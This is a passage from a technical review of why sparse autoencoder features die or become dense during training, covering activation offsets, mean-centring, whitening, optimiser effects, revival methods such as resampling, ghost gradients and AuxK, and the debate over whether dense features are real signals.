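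The same split works for any set of activations. Let μ be the average activation. At the start of training the biases are zero, and the pre-activation is

$$z_i = \underbrace{w_i \cdot \mu}_{\text{constant}} + \underbrace{w_i \cdot (x - \mu)}_{\text{varies with the input}} .$$

The constant part measures how well the feature's encoder row aligns with the average activation. To compare the sizes of the two parts, the researchers define

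$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert},$$

where σ is the list of standard deviations of the individual dimensions. When γ is large, most features are either on or off for every input before training has begun.

### The predicted death rate

If the encoder rows start as random directions of length 1, γ alone determines how many features start out dead. In d dimensions, the constant part varies across features roughly as a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation ‖μ‖/√d. Each feature's varying part has a standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√d across tokens. Its largest upward swing among N tokens is about C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) standard deviations, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For N = 100,000, C is about 4.26.

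A feature is dead by ReLU if its constant part is so negative that even the largest swing can't lift it above zero. That happens when wᵢ · μ is below −C‖σ‖/√d. Dividing both sides by the standard deviation of the constant part cancels √d and gives

$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

With γ = 2, the share of dead features is Φ(−2.13), or about 1.7%. With γ = 15, roughly the value for AlphaFold3, it is Φ(−0.28), or about 39%. The share can't exceed 50%, because only half of all random directions point away from the average activation.

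TopK selection raises the bar from zero to the value of the k-th largest pre-activation. At high γ the same k features have the largest values on nearly every input, so the bar hardly moves, and the share of features that never clear it is approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad t_k = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right),$$

where n is the number of features. With k = 64 and n = 8,192, t_k is 2.42. At γ = 15 the formula gives 98%, and AlphaFold3 did start with about 98% of its features dead. That figure includes the 39% that are always negative.

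C depends on the size of the dataset, because each distinct input gives a feature another chance to fire. With only 1,000 distinct inputs, C falls to 3.09, and the share of features dead by ReLU rises from 1.7% to about 6% at γ = 2, but only from 39% to 42% at γ = 15. A small dataset therefore adds to this kind of death mainly when the offset is modest. Repeating the same inputs gives features no new chances to fire at the start of training.

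### Testing the prediction

Simon and colleagues first tested the formula on artificial 50-dimensional activations with one constant outlier, whose size they could set. Death rates rose steadily with γ and closely followed the predicted curve for ReLU. They then changed γ by varying the spread of the activations while keeping the average fixed. The death rates followed the same curves, so they depend on the ratio γ and not just on the size of the offset.

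They then measured γ and the initial death rate in 454 layers of language, vision, protein and genomic models. The Spearman correlation, which measures how closely the rankings of two quantities agree, was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK. These values are high for a formula with nothing fitted to the data. But the 454 layers come from only 19 models, so they are far from independent, and a rank correlation doesn't show that the predicted percentages are right.

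In some layers, the formula predicts too many dead features. Its derivation assumes that the varying part follows a normal distribution, in which swings beyond 4.3 standard deviations almost never occur among 100,000 tokens. In layer 29 of ESM3, the largest swing was typically 8 standard deviations, enough to switch on features the formula counts as dead. In the worst-affected layers of the ESM models, 5–15% fewer features were dead by ReLU than predicted.

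Tokens with unusually long activation vectors inflate σ without changing which features rank highest on each token, so the researchers normalised each token before computing γ. They still trained the SAEs on the original activations. Without this normalisation, the correlation within the vision model DINOv3-7B was −0.61.

### Why training repairs the offset so slowly

Training can undo the damage if b_d learns the average activation and subtracts it, but in practice b_d learns too slowly. Most SAE studies use the Adam optimiser, which moves each parameter by at most roughly the learning rate per step in steady training. At a learning rate of 0.001, the highest that Simon and colleagues tried, 100,000 steps can move an entry of b_d by about 100. If the outlier dimension is at 1,000, most of the offset remains. Meanwhile, an encoder weight on that dimension can change by about 0.001 in one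 step, which is enough to shift the pre-activation by about 1.

Live features therefore learn to reconstruct the average long before b_d does, which leaves little error to train b_d further. On artificial data with γ = 20, b_d learned about 99% of the average within 120,000 steps when all the features were frozen, but only about 87% after a million steps of normal training.

When b_d was frozen instead, features dead by ReLU stayed dead permanently, which showed that their revival depends on b_d. Features dead by TopK still revived within about 200,000 steps. The features that had been selected on every input shrank once they had captured the average, which lowered the activation the other features needed to be selected. The same shrinkage pushed some live features below zero, where they became dead by ReLU. In one layer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, the share dead by TopK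 fell by 79 percentage points during this phase while the share dead by ReLU rose by 76, so the total number of dead features barely changed.

Recovery time depends on the absolute size of the offset as well as on γ. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a γ of about 15 and started with about 98% of features dead, but the average activation has a length of about 80,000 in AlphaFold3 and about 500 in ESM3. After the same amount of training, 98% of features were still dead on AlphaFold3, compared with 83% on ESM3. On the artificial data, 75–90% of features were still dead after 2 million steps when γ was 30 or more.

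### Removing the average first

The remedy is mean-centring, which sets b_d to the average activation before training starts and so removes the constant part of every pre-activation. This alone reduced the share of features dead at the start from 83% to near zero on ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. In layer 24 of ESM3, an uncentred SAE ended training with about 75% of its features dead, while the centred SAE's share stayed near zero throughout. GPT-2 and the Pythia language models have a low γ and gained little. Because only the offset changed, these results are much stronger evidence that the offset causes dead features than the correlation across layers is.

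In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had already initialized b_d at the geometric median of the activations, but they supported the choice only with intuition and toy problems. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations, so a few extreme tokens hardly affect it. Simon and colleagues found that this choice made little difference in 15 of their 19 models but a great deal in the other four. In one layer of the vision model DINOv3-B, 58% of features started dead without centring, 92% with the mean and none with the geometric median.

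The centred SAEs on ESM3 also captured more known biological concepts. One with 2,048 features captured 100 of 187 concepts, compared with 73 for an uncentred SAE four times as large.

### When the activations fill too few dimensions

Centring still left most features dead in one model in the main comparison, the DNA sequence model Evo1. It reduced the share of features dead at the start of training from 96% to 73%, and about 58% were dead after training. Four of the 4,096 principal components of Evo1's activations (perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them) account for 99% of the variance. Features aligned with those four get large pre-activations and fill nearly all the TopK places. None of the other features has a pre-activation that is always negative, but most never rank high enough to be selected.

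Whitening removes this imbalance by rescaling the activations so that they vary equally along every principal component. It brought the initial death rate to zero on Evo1 and on every other layer that the researchers tested. As they increased the amount of whitening, the death rate fell steadily and reached zero at about 60% of full whitening. But whitening also changes what the SAE learns, because errors then count equally in every direction, including those in which the original activations hardly varied.

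The researchers suggest measuring the effective rank, roughly the number of directions with substantial variance, to predict whether centring will be enough. They warn that centring leaves many dead features when the effective rank is below about 2% of the number of dimensions. In their own results, this didn't always happen. Of eight layers below 2%, five had more than 20% of features dead after centring, but the other three had less than 3%.

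Language models have a milder version of the problem. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) found that the outputs of attention layers, which move information between tokens, had an effective rank of about 60% of the full dimension, compared with about 90% for other activations. (They compute effective rank from singular values, while Simon and colleagues use variances, which give lower numbers for the same data.) Among published SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, those trained on activations with a lower effective rank had more dead features. Wang and colleagues call the low rank a root cause of dead features, but they write that the causal mechanism is unresolved. The gradual whitening of Evo1 is better evidence for a causal link, though in a far more extreme case.

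Active Subspace Initialization, a remedy for dead features, starts every feature within the directions where the activations vary most, without changing the data. It greatly reduced the number of dead features on attention outputs. It worked on Evo1 only when Simon and colleagues restricted all 8,192 features to one or two dimensions, which defeats the purpose of having so many.

### Always-on and never-on features

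An offset that makes some features never fire also makes others fire on every token. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, the two groups start out the same size in a ReLU SAE, each with a share of Φ(−C/γ). At γ = 15, about 39% of features never fire, 39% always fire, and 22% depend on the input. Someone who looked only at the dense features might blame too weak a sparsity penalty instead of the offset.

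Even without an offset, TopK selection makes surviving features fire more often as others die, because the survivors have to fill all k places on every input. With k = 64 and 8,192 live features, the average firing rate is 0.8%. If 98% of the features are dead, the remaining 164 or so fire on 39% of tokens on average, so most of them can be dense simply because the others are dead.

*Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) reports the same pattern in another field. In preliminary tests with an L1 penalty, a small set of features fired on every example while most of the dictionary went unused. The researchers then switched to TopK with an auxiliary loss. They did not report γ, so an offset is a plausible but untested explanation.

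An SAE with few dead features can still have features that fire too often. Centred JumpReLU SAEs on Evo1 and AlphaFold3 had no dead features, but their L0 was above 640 when the target was 64. Their features fired at an average rate of at least 7.8%, close to the threshold for a dense feature.

All of this can happen with large datasets too. If an SAE trained on scarce data has many dense features, it is worth measuring γ before attributing them to the amount of data, since the measurement takes a single pass over a batch of activations.

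### Features that die during training

Features that are active at the start can also die during training. The clearest evidence is for the sparsity penalty as a cause. Simon and colleagues trained centred ReLU SAEs on Stable Diffusion 3.5, varying only the L1 coefficient. No features were dead at the start, but at the highest coefficient, 0.1, about 80% died. The L1 penalty lowers a feature's pre-activation every time it fires. If the feature doesn't yet reduce the reconstruction error enough to offset this, it eventually stops firing on any input.

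A tight limit on active features has a similar effect in TopK SAEs. In the weather-model study, dead features took much longer to recover in SAEs with a lower k, and some of these SAEs never reached 90% of features firing.

High learning rates make each training step larger and small batches make it noisier, so a single step is more likely to push a feature into the region where it never fires. Bricken and colleagues list both among the apparent causes of dead features, along with too many training steps, the choice of optimiser and repeated data, but they ran no controlled comparison of these factors. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues tested several of them in ordinary networks and found that raising the learning rate, shrinking the batch or strengthening the regularisation (a penalty on the size of the weights) each increased the number of dead units. In their image classifier, most units that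 died did so early in training, and few recovered.

The evidence on learning rates is less clear for SAEs. Simon and colleagues write that changing the learning rate alone could raise the death rate on artificial data from near zero to over 90%, with or without preprocessing. But they also report that in the same experiment, the death rate for centred SAEs stayed below 6% at every learning rate they tried, over a hundredfold range.

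The optimiser can also cause features to go dead. Adam divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. Both averages fade slowly, so a weight keeps moving for a while after its gradient drops to zero. A feature that has just stopped firing can therefore drift further from the inputs that would switch it on. If a feature fires rarely, its average of squares shrinks almost to zero between firings. With Adam's usual settings, one gradient after a long silence moves a weight by about 3 times the learning rate at once, and by about 32 times in total over the following steps, almost regardless of the gradient's size, which can be enough to switch the feature off again.

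*Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner* (2023) named this effect stale momentum. In a network trained on small images, the researchers found that Adam moved dead neurons most, while a simpler optimiser with momentum moved them less. With Adam, neurons kept dying until they fired on no training or validation image. A variant called SparseAdam avoids the problem by updating a weight and its running averages only when the gradient is not zero. Wang and colleagues combined it with their initialisation on an SAE with a million features and cut the share of dead features from 87% to below 1%. The initialisation alone had left many features dead at that size, so changing the optimiser evidently helped.

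### The ultralow-density cluster

Stale momentum and strong penalties both do the most harm to features that rarely fire, and the first large SAEs had many of these. Bricken and colleagues suspected that their cluster of ultralow-density features came from the SAE's training rather than the language model. Longer training killed more of these features, which suggests that many were already dying.

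In Nanda's replication, the features in the rare cluster had nearly identical encoder vectors, and on one input 95% of them fired together. Their decoder vectors were not similar, so features that detected almost the same thing added unrelated directions to the reconstruction. The shared encoder direction appeared again when he trained with a different random seed, which suggested that it came from the language model's activations. He could not find a meaning for it. When he trained an SAE whose features had to be perpendicular to that direction, a new rare cluster formed around a different direction.

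Features that fire together also make counts of dead features unreliable. If 95% of a cluster fires on one unusual input, the whole cluster can look dead just because the test data don't include that input.

In February 2024, Anthropic published a likely explanation. The features in the cluster put almost all their encoder weight on neurons of the language model that are only weakly active across the whole dataset. After the SAE subtracts b_d, each of these neurons has a nearly constant, nonzero value. Suppose a feature has no useful decoder direction, so the gradient pushes its activation down whenever it fires. Each such step subtracts a small multiple of the input, x − b_d, from the feature's encoder row. On ordinary neurons, the input varies between firings, and the weights shrink towards zero. The input on the weakly active neurons stays about the same, so the steps add up until the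 weights there have the opposite sign to the input and act as an extra negative bias.

The same constant values push every failed feature in the same direction, so the encoder vectors point in similar directions, even across random seeds. The decoder vectors get no common push and stay close to random. The account also fits Nanda's failed repair, since blocking one shared direction doesn't give the features a useful one. Anthropic confirmed some of the account's implications on larger models but presented it as a research note, without publishing the measurements. On this account, the cluster is a side effect of the L1 penalty, which switches features off before they learn to represent anything useful.

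## Resampling and auxiliary losses that revive dead features

The basic loss gives a dead feature no gradient, so reviving the feature requires an intervention. Resampling overwrites the feature's weights partway through training. Ghost gradients, AuxK and the pre-activation loss instead add a loss term that provides a gradient even while the feature is inactive.

### Resampling

In their run of 1 million training steps, Bricken and colleagues replaced dead features as follows:

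1. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, find the features that have not fired in the previous 12,500 steps.
2. Compute the SAE's loss on 819,200 random inputs.
3. Give each input a chance of selection proportional to the square of its loss.
4. For each dead feature, draw one input, scale it to length 1 and make it the feature's decoder direction.
5. Point the feature's encoder row the same way, with 0.2 times the average length of the live features' rows, and set its encoder bias to zero.
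6. Reset the Adam optimiser's running averages for every weight and bias that changed.

With 8,192 activations per step, the 12,500-step window covers about 102 million activations. A feature that fires once in ten million tokens would fire about ten times in that window, so it would almost never count as dead. Resampling therefore replaces features that never fire in the window but keeps most of the ultralow-density cluster. All four checks fall in the first tenth of the run, so resampling does not replace features that die later.

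Squaring the loss concentrates the new features on the inputs that the SAE reconstructs worst. If three inputs have losses of 1, 2 and 10, the third has a 95% chance of being selected, compared with 77% if the chance were proportional to the unsquared loss.

The factor of 0.2 keeps a new feature from overshooting. Suppose the drawn input has length 10, the SAE already reconstructs 6 of it in the right direction, the average encoder row has length 1, and the decoder bias is zero. The squared error is then 4² = 16. An encoder row of average length would give the new feature a value of 10 and raise the squared error to 6² = 36. At 0.2 times that length, the value is 2 and the squared error falls to 2² = 4.

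Bricken and colleagues call the small encoder row and the zero bias crucial because they make the new feature fire only weakly, which limits its interference with the rest of the SAE. But with a zero bias, the feature fires on every input that has a positive dot product with its encoder row after the SAE subtracts b_d. That could be a large share of the data until training adjusts the weights. Adding many such features at once would disturb the reconstruction the live features had already learned. This may explain why the team still saw spikes in the loss, and why training diverged when they resampled too often.

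Resetting Adam clears the two running averages left over from the old weights. This probably changes little for a fully silent feature, because with Adam's usual settings both averages fade almost to zero within 12,500 steps without a gradient.

Another weakness is that the new decoder direction copies the whole input, including the parts that other features already reconstruct well. If the input is a token in an Arabic news story about football, the new direction mixes Arabic, news and football with whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Training then has to remove the parts that live features already cover.

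Bricken and colleagues report that resampling lowered the total loss and increased the number of features in the interpretable hump. It did better than both no resampling and giving dead features new random weights. They suggest resampling gives the SAE more chances to find a promising direction, but they published no rigorous ablations, meaning experiments that remove one component at a time.

Nanda used plain random weights for resampling in his replication, *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*. About 60% of his features fell in the rare cluster, a far larger share than in Anthropic's main SAE. He names the simpler resampling as one possible reason but isn't sure. The two projects also studied different language models and used different cutoffs, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of resampling. Removing the rare features lowered his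 measure of reconstruction only from 92% to 91%.

Resampling also slows training. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024) describes runs with three rounds of resampling. Both parts of the loss jumped after each round and took a long time to settle. When many features were dead, resampling was a little like restarting training. The paper also reports that resampling seemed to remove dense features, but gives no measurements.

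### Ghost gradients

In January 2024, Anthropic proposed ghost gradients as a replacement for resampling. The method runs the SAE a second time using only its dead features, here those that have not fired for 2 million tokens, and trains them to reproduce what the live features missed. Write r = x − x̂ for the remaining error, D for the set of dead features, zᵢ for a feature's pre-activation and dᵢ for its decoder direction. Then

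$$g = \sum_{i \in D} \exp(z_i)\, d_i, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ghost}} = c\,\lVert r - s\,g \rVert_2^2,$$

$$s = \frac{\lVert r \rVert}{2\lVert g \rVert}, \qquad c = \frac{\lVert r \rVert_2^2}{\lVert r - s\,g \rVert_2^2}.$$

The exponential replaces the ReLU because the ReLU's slope is zero for an inactive feature. A dead feature with a pre-activation of −3 has a ghost value of about 0.05 and an equal slope, so its encoder row gets a gradient.

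The factor s scales the dead features' combined output to half the length of the error. The factor c scales the ghost loss to equal the ordinary reconstruction error, so only the gradient of the ghost loss matters. Training treats both factors as constants.

Anthropic's reasoning is that an output shorter than the error can usually improve by growing, and it can grow only if the pre-activations rise. That depends on the output pointing roughly the right way. Let θ be the angle between g and r. Raising every dead feature's pre-activation by a small amount δ changes the squared distance between r and sg by

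$$-\lVert r \rVert_2^2 \left(\cos\theta - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\delta .$$

This is a reduction only if θ is less than 60 degrees. At wider angles, the gradient pushes the dead features' pre-activations down on the whole. But it also turns their decoder directions towards the error, which may later bring the angle below 60 degrees.

Anthropic reported that SAEs trained this way had very few dead features, often none, and performed at least as well as resampled SAEs with the same number of live features. The method roughly doubled the SAE's compute, but the team argued that this could be worthwhile because more than half the features of a very large SAE could be dead even with resampling. The note includes no measurements to support the comparison.

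In February, Anthropic disclosed a bug that marked every feature as dead at the start of training, so all of them received ghost gradients. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse. The team also reported that ghost gradients greatly improved SAEs on one-layer models but made little difference on larger ones, and it did not understand why or when they helped. In March, Anthropic wrote that several of its earlier improvements no longer had a meaningful effect after other changes and bug fixes. It added notices to the January and February updates saying that its views on ghost gradients had changed.

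The GPT-2 project's implementation of ghost gradients also had a bug. The code computed exp(ReLU(z)) instead of exp(z). For a dead feature, ReLU(z) is 0 and has zero slope, so the ghost value was always 1 and the encoder row still got no gradient. The researcher had first credited ghost gradients with much of a drop in training time from 20 hours to 3, but the faster run also had half as many features (25,000 instead of 50,000) and used 300 million tokens instead of 1 billion. After running ablations, the researcher concluded that the smaller number of features had hidden the bug, because smaller SAEs have fewer dead features anyway. A corrected version reduced the number of dead features.

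Anthropic later dropped both methods in a training recipe published in its Transformer Circuits Thread, because less than 1% of features were dead at the end of training. The recipe raises the L1 coefficient from zero over the first 5% of steps, which gives features time to become useful before the full penalty applies. The death rate isn't this low at every scale, and it was higher in Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE.

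### AuxK

Gao and colleagues kept the idea of fitting dead features to the remaining error but dropped the exponential and the rescaling. Their auxiliary loss, AuxK, selects the k_aux dead features with the largest pre-activations on each input and uses them to reconstruct r:

$$\hat{r} = \sum_{i \in D_{\text{aux}}} z_i\, d_i, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\, \lVert r - \hat{r} \rVert_2^2 ,$$

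where D_aux is the set of selected dead features. The team typically set α to 1/32 and k_aux to a power of two near half the activation's dimension, such as 512 for GPT-2 Small, and found that neither setting needed careful tuning. AuxK adds only about 10% to the compute because it reuses the pre-activations from the main pass.

AuxK suits TopK SAEs because it ranks dead features only against one another. In the earlier example with k = 1, feature B was dead only because feature A always ranked higher. AuxK leaves A out of the selection, so B gets a gradient. Feature C, whose pre-activation was always negative, is harder to revive. If the code also applies a ReLU to the selected features, C's value is zero and it still gets no gradient. A large constant offset in the activations (high γ) produces many features like C, so mean-centring is the more direct remedy.

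Gao and colleagues tested ways to prevent dead features by training SAEs with 2 million features on GPT-2 Small with k = 32. Without any countermeasure, up to 90% of features were dead. Most of the improvement came from combining AuxK with tied initialisation, in which each encoder row starts parallel to its feature's decoder direction. With either method or both, the number of dead features spiked early and then generally declined. The SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4 used both methods, and 7% of its features, or about 1.1 million, were dead.

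AuxK compares less favourably with resampling than these figures suggest. The team's L1 baselines on GPT-2 Small used four rounds of resampling and had about as few dead features as the TopK SAEs, or fewer. AuxK's clearer advantages are that it works continuously and causes no scheduled jumps in the loss. A minor fault is that the auxiliary loss very occasionally produced an invalid number at large scale, and the team set the loss to zero for that step to keep the run from collapsing.

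AuxK may also help explain why the histograms from Gao and colleagues have a single hump, while those from Bricken and colleagues have a separate ultralow-density cluster. Features that fire less than about once in ten million tokens are repeatedly classed as dead and get a gradient from AuxK, which in effect sets a rough lower limit on the firing rate. But the two teams also used different activation functions, so AuxK may not be the only reason.

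### The pre-activation loss

Anthropic's January 2025 update describes a simpler penalty for JumpReLU SAEs with thresholds θᵢ:

$$\mathcal{L}_P = \lambda_P \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(\theta_i - z_i)\, \lVert d_i \rVert_2 .$$

If a feature's pre-activation is below its threshold, the loss pushes it up, and the push stops once the feature fires. (The published formula has the feature's value where zᵢ stands here. For a silent feature that value is zero, so the encoder row would get no gradient. The name of the loss suggests that the pre-activation is what the team meant.)

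Ghost gradients and AuxK push a dead feature in a direction that would reduce the reconstruction error. The pre-activation loss doesn't use information about the error. It pushes every silent feature's pre-activation upward in proportion to the length of the feature's decoder direction, even if the pre-activation is negative on every input. Once the feature fires, it still has to learn something useful from the reconstruction error.

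The push also applies to live features. A healthy feature that fires on one token in 100,000 gets the push on the other 99,999, so the coefficient must be very small. Anthropic uses λ_P = 3 × 10⁻⁶. Averaged over many inputs, the gradient raises the feature's bias and turns its encoder row towards the average activation. Too large a coefficient could therefore make features fire on typical inputs and become dense, but Anthropic's update doesn't report the firing rates needed to test this.

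Anthropic calls the loss extremely helpful in reducing dead features but says it did not extensively ablate the recipe. To protect further against dead features, the recipe raises the sparsity coefficient from zero over the whole of training. It also sets the initial biases so that about 10,000 features fire on each input, which the team considers important for avoiding dead features. In an SAE with 1 million features, each feature then starts with a firing rate of about 1%. With 16,384 features, the rate would be about 61%, so a small SAE would begin training with all its features dense.

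| Method | When a feature counts as dead | What it moves towards | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | silent for 12,500 steps | one badly reconstructed input | loss spikes and time to recover |
| Ghost gradients | silent for 2 million tokens | the remaining error | about double the compute |
| AuxK | silent for 10 million tokens | the remaining error | about 10% more compute |
| Pre-activation loss | no check; acts on any feature silent on the current input | its firing threshold | not reported |

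### Near-dead features that auxiliary losses leave behind

A revived feature can still be useless if it settles at a very low firing rate. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found near-dead features at an L0 of 15 even though their BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs both had an auxiliary loss to revive dead features. The SAEs had 4,096 features and trained on 200 million artificial samples, with five random seeds for each L0. The researchers counted dead features over 1 million samples.

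Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take these features as a sign that training settled into a poor local minimum, a solution that small changes to the weights can't improve.

The design of the data rules out two less troubling explanations. The SAEs had not run out of concepts to learn, since there were four times as many concepts as features. The features also activated too rarely to be detecting a rare concept, since even the rarest concept was set to occur about once in 2,000 samples, or roughly 500 times in the test data.

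AuxK worked poorly in Matryoshka SAEs partly because it trained every dead feature on the error left by the full SAE. The smallest nested subset, which had 128 features, had to reconstruct the activation on its own, so its error was much larger. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave each subset its own auxiliary loss, fitted to that subset's remaining error. This produced fewer dead features and better SAEs, especially at low L0, but some dead features remained.

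The paper's version of AuxK also weakens as fewer features remain dead, because it multiplies the loss by the number of dead features divided by k_aux, up to a maximum of 1. With 768 dimensions, k_aux is 384, so if 38 features are dead, the loss has only about a tenth of its full weight. The paper does not test whether this scaling contributes to the remaining dead features.

Some of the other SAEs needed no revival. L1 SAEs had no problem with dead features as long as the L1 coefficient rose gradually. Matching Pursuit SAEs never had dead features, though they recovered the true concepts poorly.

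### What revival can't supply

All of these methods give a dead feature new weights or a gradient, but none adds training examples. If a concept appears only ten times in the training set, a revived feature still has only those ten examples to learn from.

On a small training set, resampling could also create a feature from a single unusual input. With 1 million activations and the 2023 settings, the 819,200 inputs used to calculate the loss would be 82% of the set, so an outlier would probably be among them at each check. If its loss were 1,000 times that of a typical input, squaring the loss would make it a million times as likely to be drawn as a typical input. It would then seed about 55% of the dead features.

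Bricken and colleagues used each activation once, so a resampled feature could survive only if similar inputs kept arriving. With repeated epochs, the input that seeded the feature returns on every pass. A feature that fires only on that input can then keep reducing the training loss, and the L1 penalty doesn't remove it if its value on that input is large enough.

The usual checks would miss such a feature. With 1 million activations, AuxK's 10-million-token window spans ten epochs, and the 12,500-step window for resampling spans about 102 epochs. Any feature that fires on even one training example fires once per epoch and counts as live. With AuxK, dead features may also learn to fit noise particular to individual examples, since this noise is part of the remaining error on a small training set.

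This is an inference from how the methods work, since none of the experiments above varies the size of the training set while using a revival method. The closest evidence is from Gao and colleagues, whose resampled L1 baselines trained for 8 epochs of 6.4 billion tokens and ended with few dead features. Repeating data therefore doesn't prevent revival when the dataset is very large, but this may not hold for small datasets. The number of live features also doesn't show whether they represent concepts or single examples.

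Seeding a feature on something that several inputs share may help keep it from memorising a single input. In a forum comment, Peigne suggested extracting rare directions from batches of badly reconstructed inputs instead of copying the single worst one. The proposal is untested, but a direction that recurs across different texts is less likely to be an accident of one example. Testing features on held-out text is a more direct check, because a feature that has memorised one input would fire in every training epoch and almost never on new text. The held-out sample has to be large enough to contain rare concepts, or useful rare features will also fail the test.

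## Dense features: artefacts or real signals

A dead feature is wasted, but researchers disagree about whether a dense one is. Some argue that dense features are training failures, caused by an optimiser that settled on a poor solution or by the wrong kind of sparsity penalty. Others argue that a language model carries some information on most tokens, such as how far it is into a text, so a feature that tracks this information has to fire often. Some penalties remove dense features, which would leave a gap in the reconstruction if those features were real signals.

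### The case for a training failure

Gao and colleagues manually examined the densest features of many SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. The ten densest features of an SAE often included pairs whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity close to −1. The rarer feature in each pair always seemed uninterpretable. They conjectured that the pairs were symptoms of optimisation failure, in which the denser feature fires on tokens where it shouldn't and the rarer one cancels it by adding the opposite direction. For example, if a feature for repetitive text fires at 0.8 on an ordinary sentence, its opposite can also fire at 0.8 and bring the sum back to zero, so two of the k active features contribute nothing to the reconstruction.

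The same inspection also gave early evidence that dense features can be real signals. The two densest features were the same in every SAE. One fired more strongly towards the end of the text (on about 40% of tokens), and the other fired more strongly towards the beginning (about 35%), except on the first token.

The third-densest feature supports both positions. It fired on about 30% of tokens and usually had a value between 14.6 and 14.8 on the first token of a text. Its other activations were much smaller and looked uninterpretable, and the team suspected interference with the first-token direction. The texts were 64 tokens long, so first tokens make up only 1.6% of the data, and about 95% of this feature's activations must fall on later tokens. The feature tracks a real signal, but noise makes it dense. A recurring feature for repetitive text, which fired on about 20% of tokens, had the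 same flaw. Its strongest activations were on series of dates, chapter numbers and chess notation, while randomly chosen ones usually seemed unrelated.

A high L0 makes dense features more common. As k approaches the dimension of the activations, an SAE can reconstruct well by learning the k directions with the most variance and using them on nearly every token. In the GPT-2 Small SAEs, whose activations have 768 dimensions, solutions with many dense features began to appear around k = 256 and were clear at k = 512. Anecdotally, these features were noticeably harder to interpret. In the smallest SAEs, some density was unavoidable, since 512 active features out of 2,048 means an average firing rate of 25%.

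In June 2024, Anthropic published informal notes comparing firing rates across three methods:

| SAE | L0 | Features firing on over 1% of tokens | Features firing on over 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 50 | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
| TopK, k = 20 | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| L1 | 38 | 13 | 360 |

TopK had the most high-frequency features, even at the lower L0. The Gated SAE had more features than the L1 SAE that fired over 0.1% of the time, but slightly fewer that fired over 1% of the time. The comparison may be unfair to TopK because the team had not added an auxiliary loss to revive dead features. If many features died, the remaining ones would have fired more often.

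At k = 100, the team saw dozens of features that fired on more than 10% of tokens and seemed largely uninterpretable. But they found encouraging results among the densest features of an SAE with k = 20 and 256,000 features, trained on an 18-layer model. They concluded that dense features are pathological at high L0 but not at low L0, where newer methods can still reconstruct well. They also became less critical of the tanh penalty, which they had abandoned partly because of its dense features.

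More recent work on a model that predicts the structures of biomolecules suggests the same. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the researchers first compared reproducible and unreproducible features with matched firing rates and found no difference in interpretability. They attribute this to the matching, which had placed both groups in a high-frequency band where almost no feature had a clear meaning, so they studied rarer features instead.

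A feature can also become dense when an SAE is applied to activations unlike its training data. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, took an SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and ran it on the same tokens at layer 10. One feature went from firing on 1–3% of tokens to 84–99%. The SAE could no longer reconstruct the activations at all, so this density isn't evidence of a signal in the model. A feature for foreign words in English text also fired very widely on French Wikipedia, though there it was arguably still detecting foreign words.

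None of these observations establishes what causes dense features in ordinary use. A feature that looks uninterpretable may track something nobody has recognised yet.

### Retraining without the dense directions

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested what causes dense features by removing directions from the activations and training a new SAE. The new SAE should still form dense features from the remaining directions if training tends to produce them whatever the data, but not if they depend on the signals that were removed.

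The researchers used layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, and its residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads and adds to. The experiment had four steps:

1. Train a TopK SAE on 1 billion tokens of web text.
2. Find the features that fire on more than 10% of tokens, and remove from every activation the part that lies in the subspace their directions span.
3. Train a second SAE on what is left.
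4. As a control, remove the subspace of an equally large set of non-dense features instead, and train a third SAE.

If the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the removed subspace, step 2 replaces each activation x with

$$x' = x - UU^{\top}x .$$

The researchers ran the experiment with 16,384 and 32,768 features and measured firing rates on 100 million tokens. At both sizes, the SAE trained without the dense subspace had far fewer dense features than the original or the control, and the researchers describe it as having virtually none.

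This result is hard to explain if dense features come from the training method alone. If k was the same throughout, the second SAE used just as many features per token, but it spread the activity over features that fired less often.

Sun and colleagues also counted dense features throughout these training runs. The counts levelled off within about the first 100,000 steps, and longer training did not reduce them. This rules out unfinished training as the cause of dense features. It is weaker evidence against optimisation failure, because an SAE stuck in a poor local minimum would show the same plateau. The runs also used a large corpus, so the result may not hold for longer training on a small, repeated dataset.

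The control leaves a gap in the argument because it matched the number of features removed but not the variance removed. An earlier workshop paper, *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* (Stolfo et al., 2025), reported that dense features align with the directions in which the activations vary most. Removing these directions probably changes the activations much more than removing an equal number of rare features. In the DNA model Evo1, a few dominant directions were enough to fill nearly all the TopK places, so removing such directions could by itself spread activity more evenly. A control that removed the same amount of variance would test this.

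A constant offset in the activations is another possible confound, since it makes some features fire on every token. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a related workshop abstract, reports that dense features are unusually similar in direction to the SAE's bias, which usually absorbs at least part of the average activation. Removing the dense subspace may therefore have removed some of the offset. The offset can't explain most of the dense features, though, because they typically fire on only 10% to 50% of tokens. Repeating the experiment on mean-centred activations would show how much the offset contributes.

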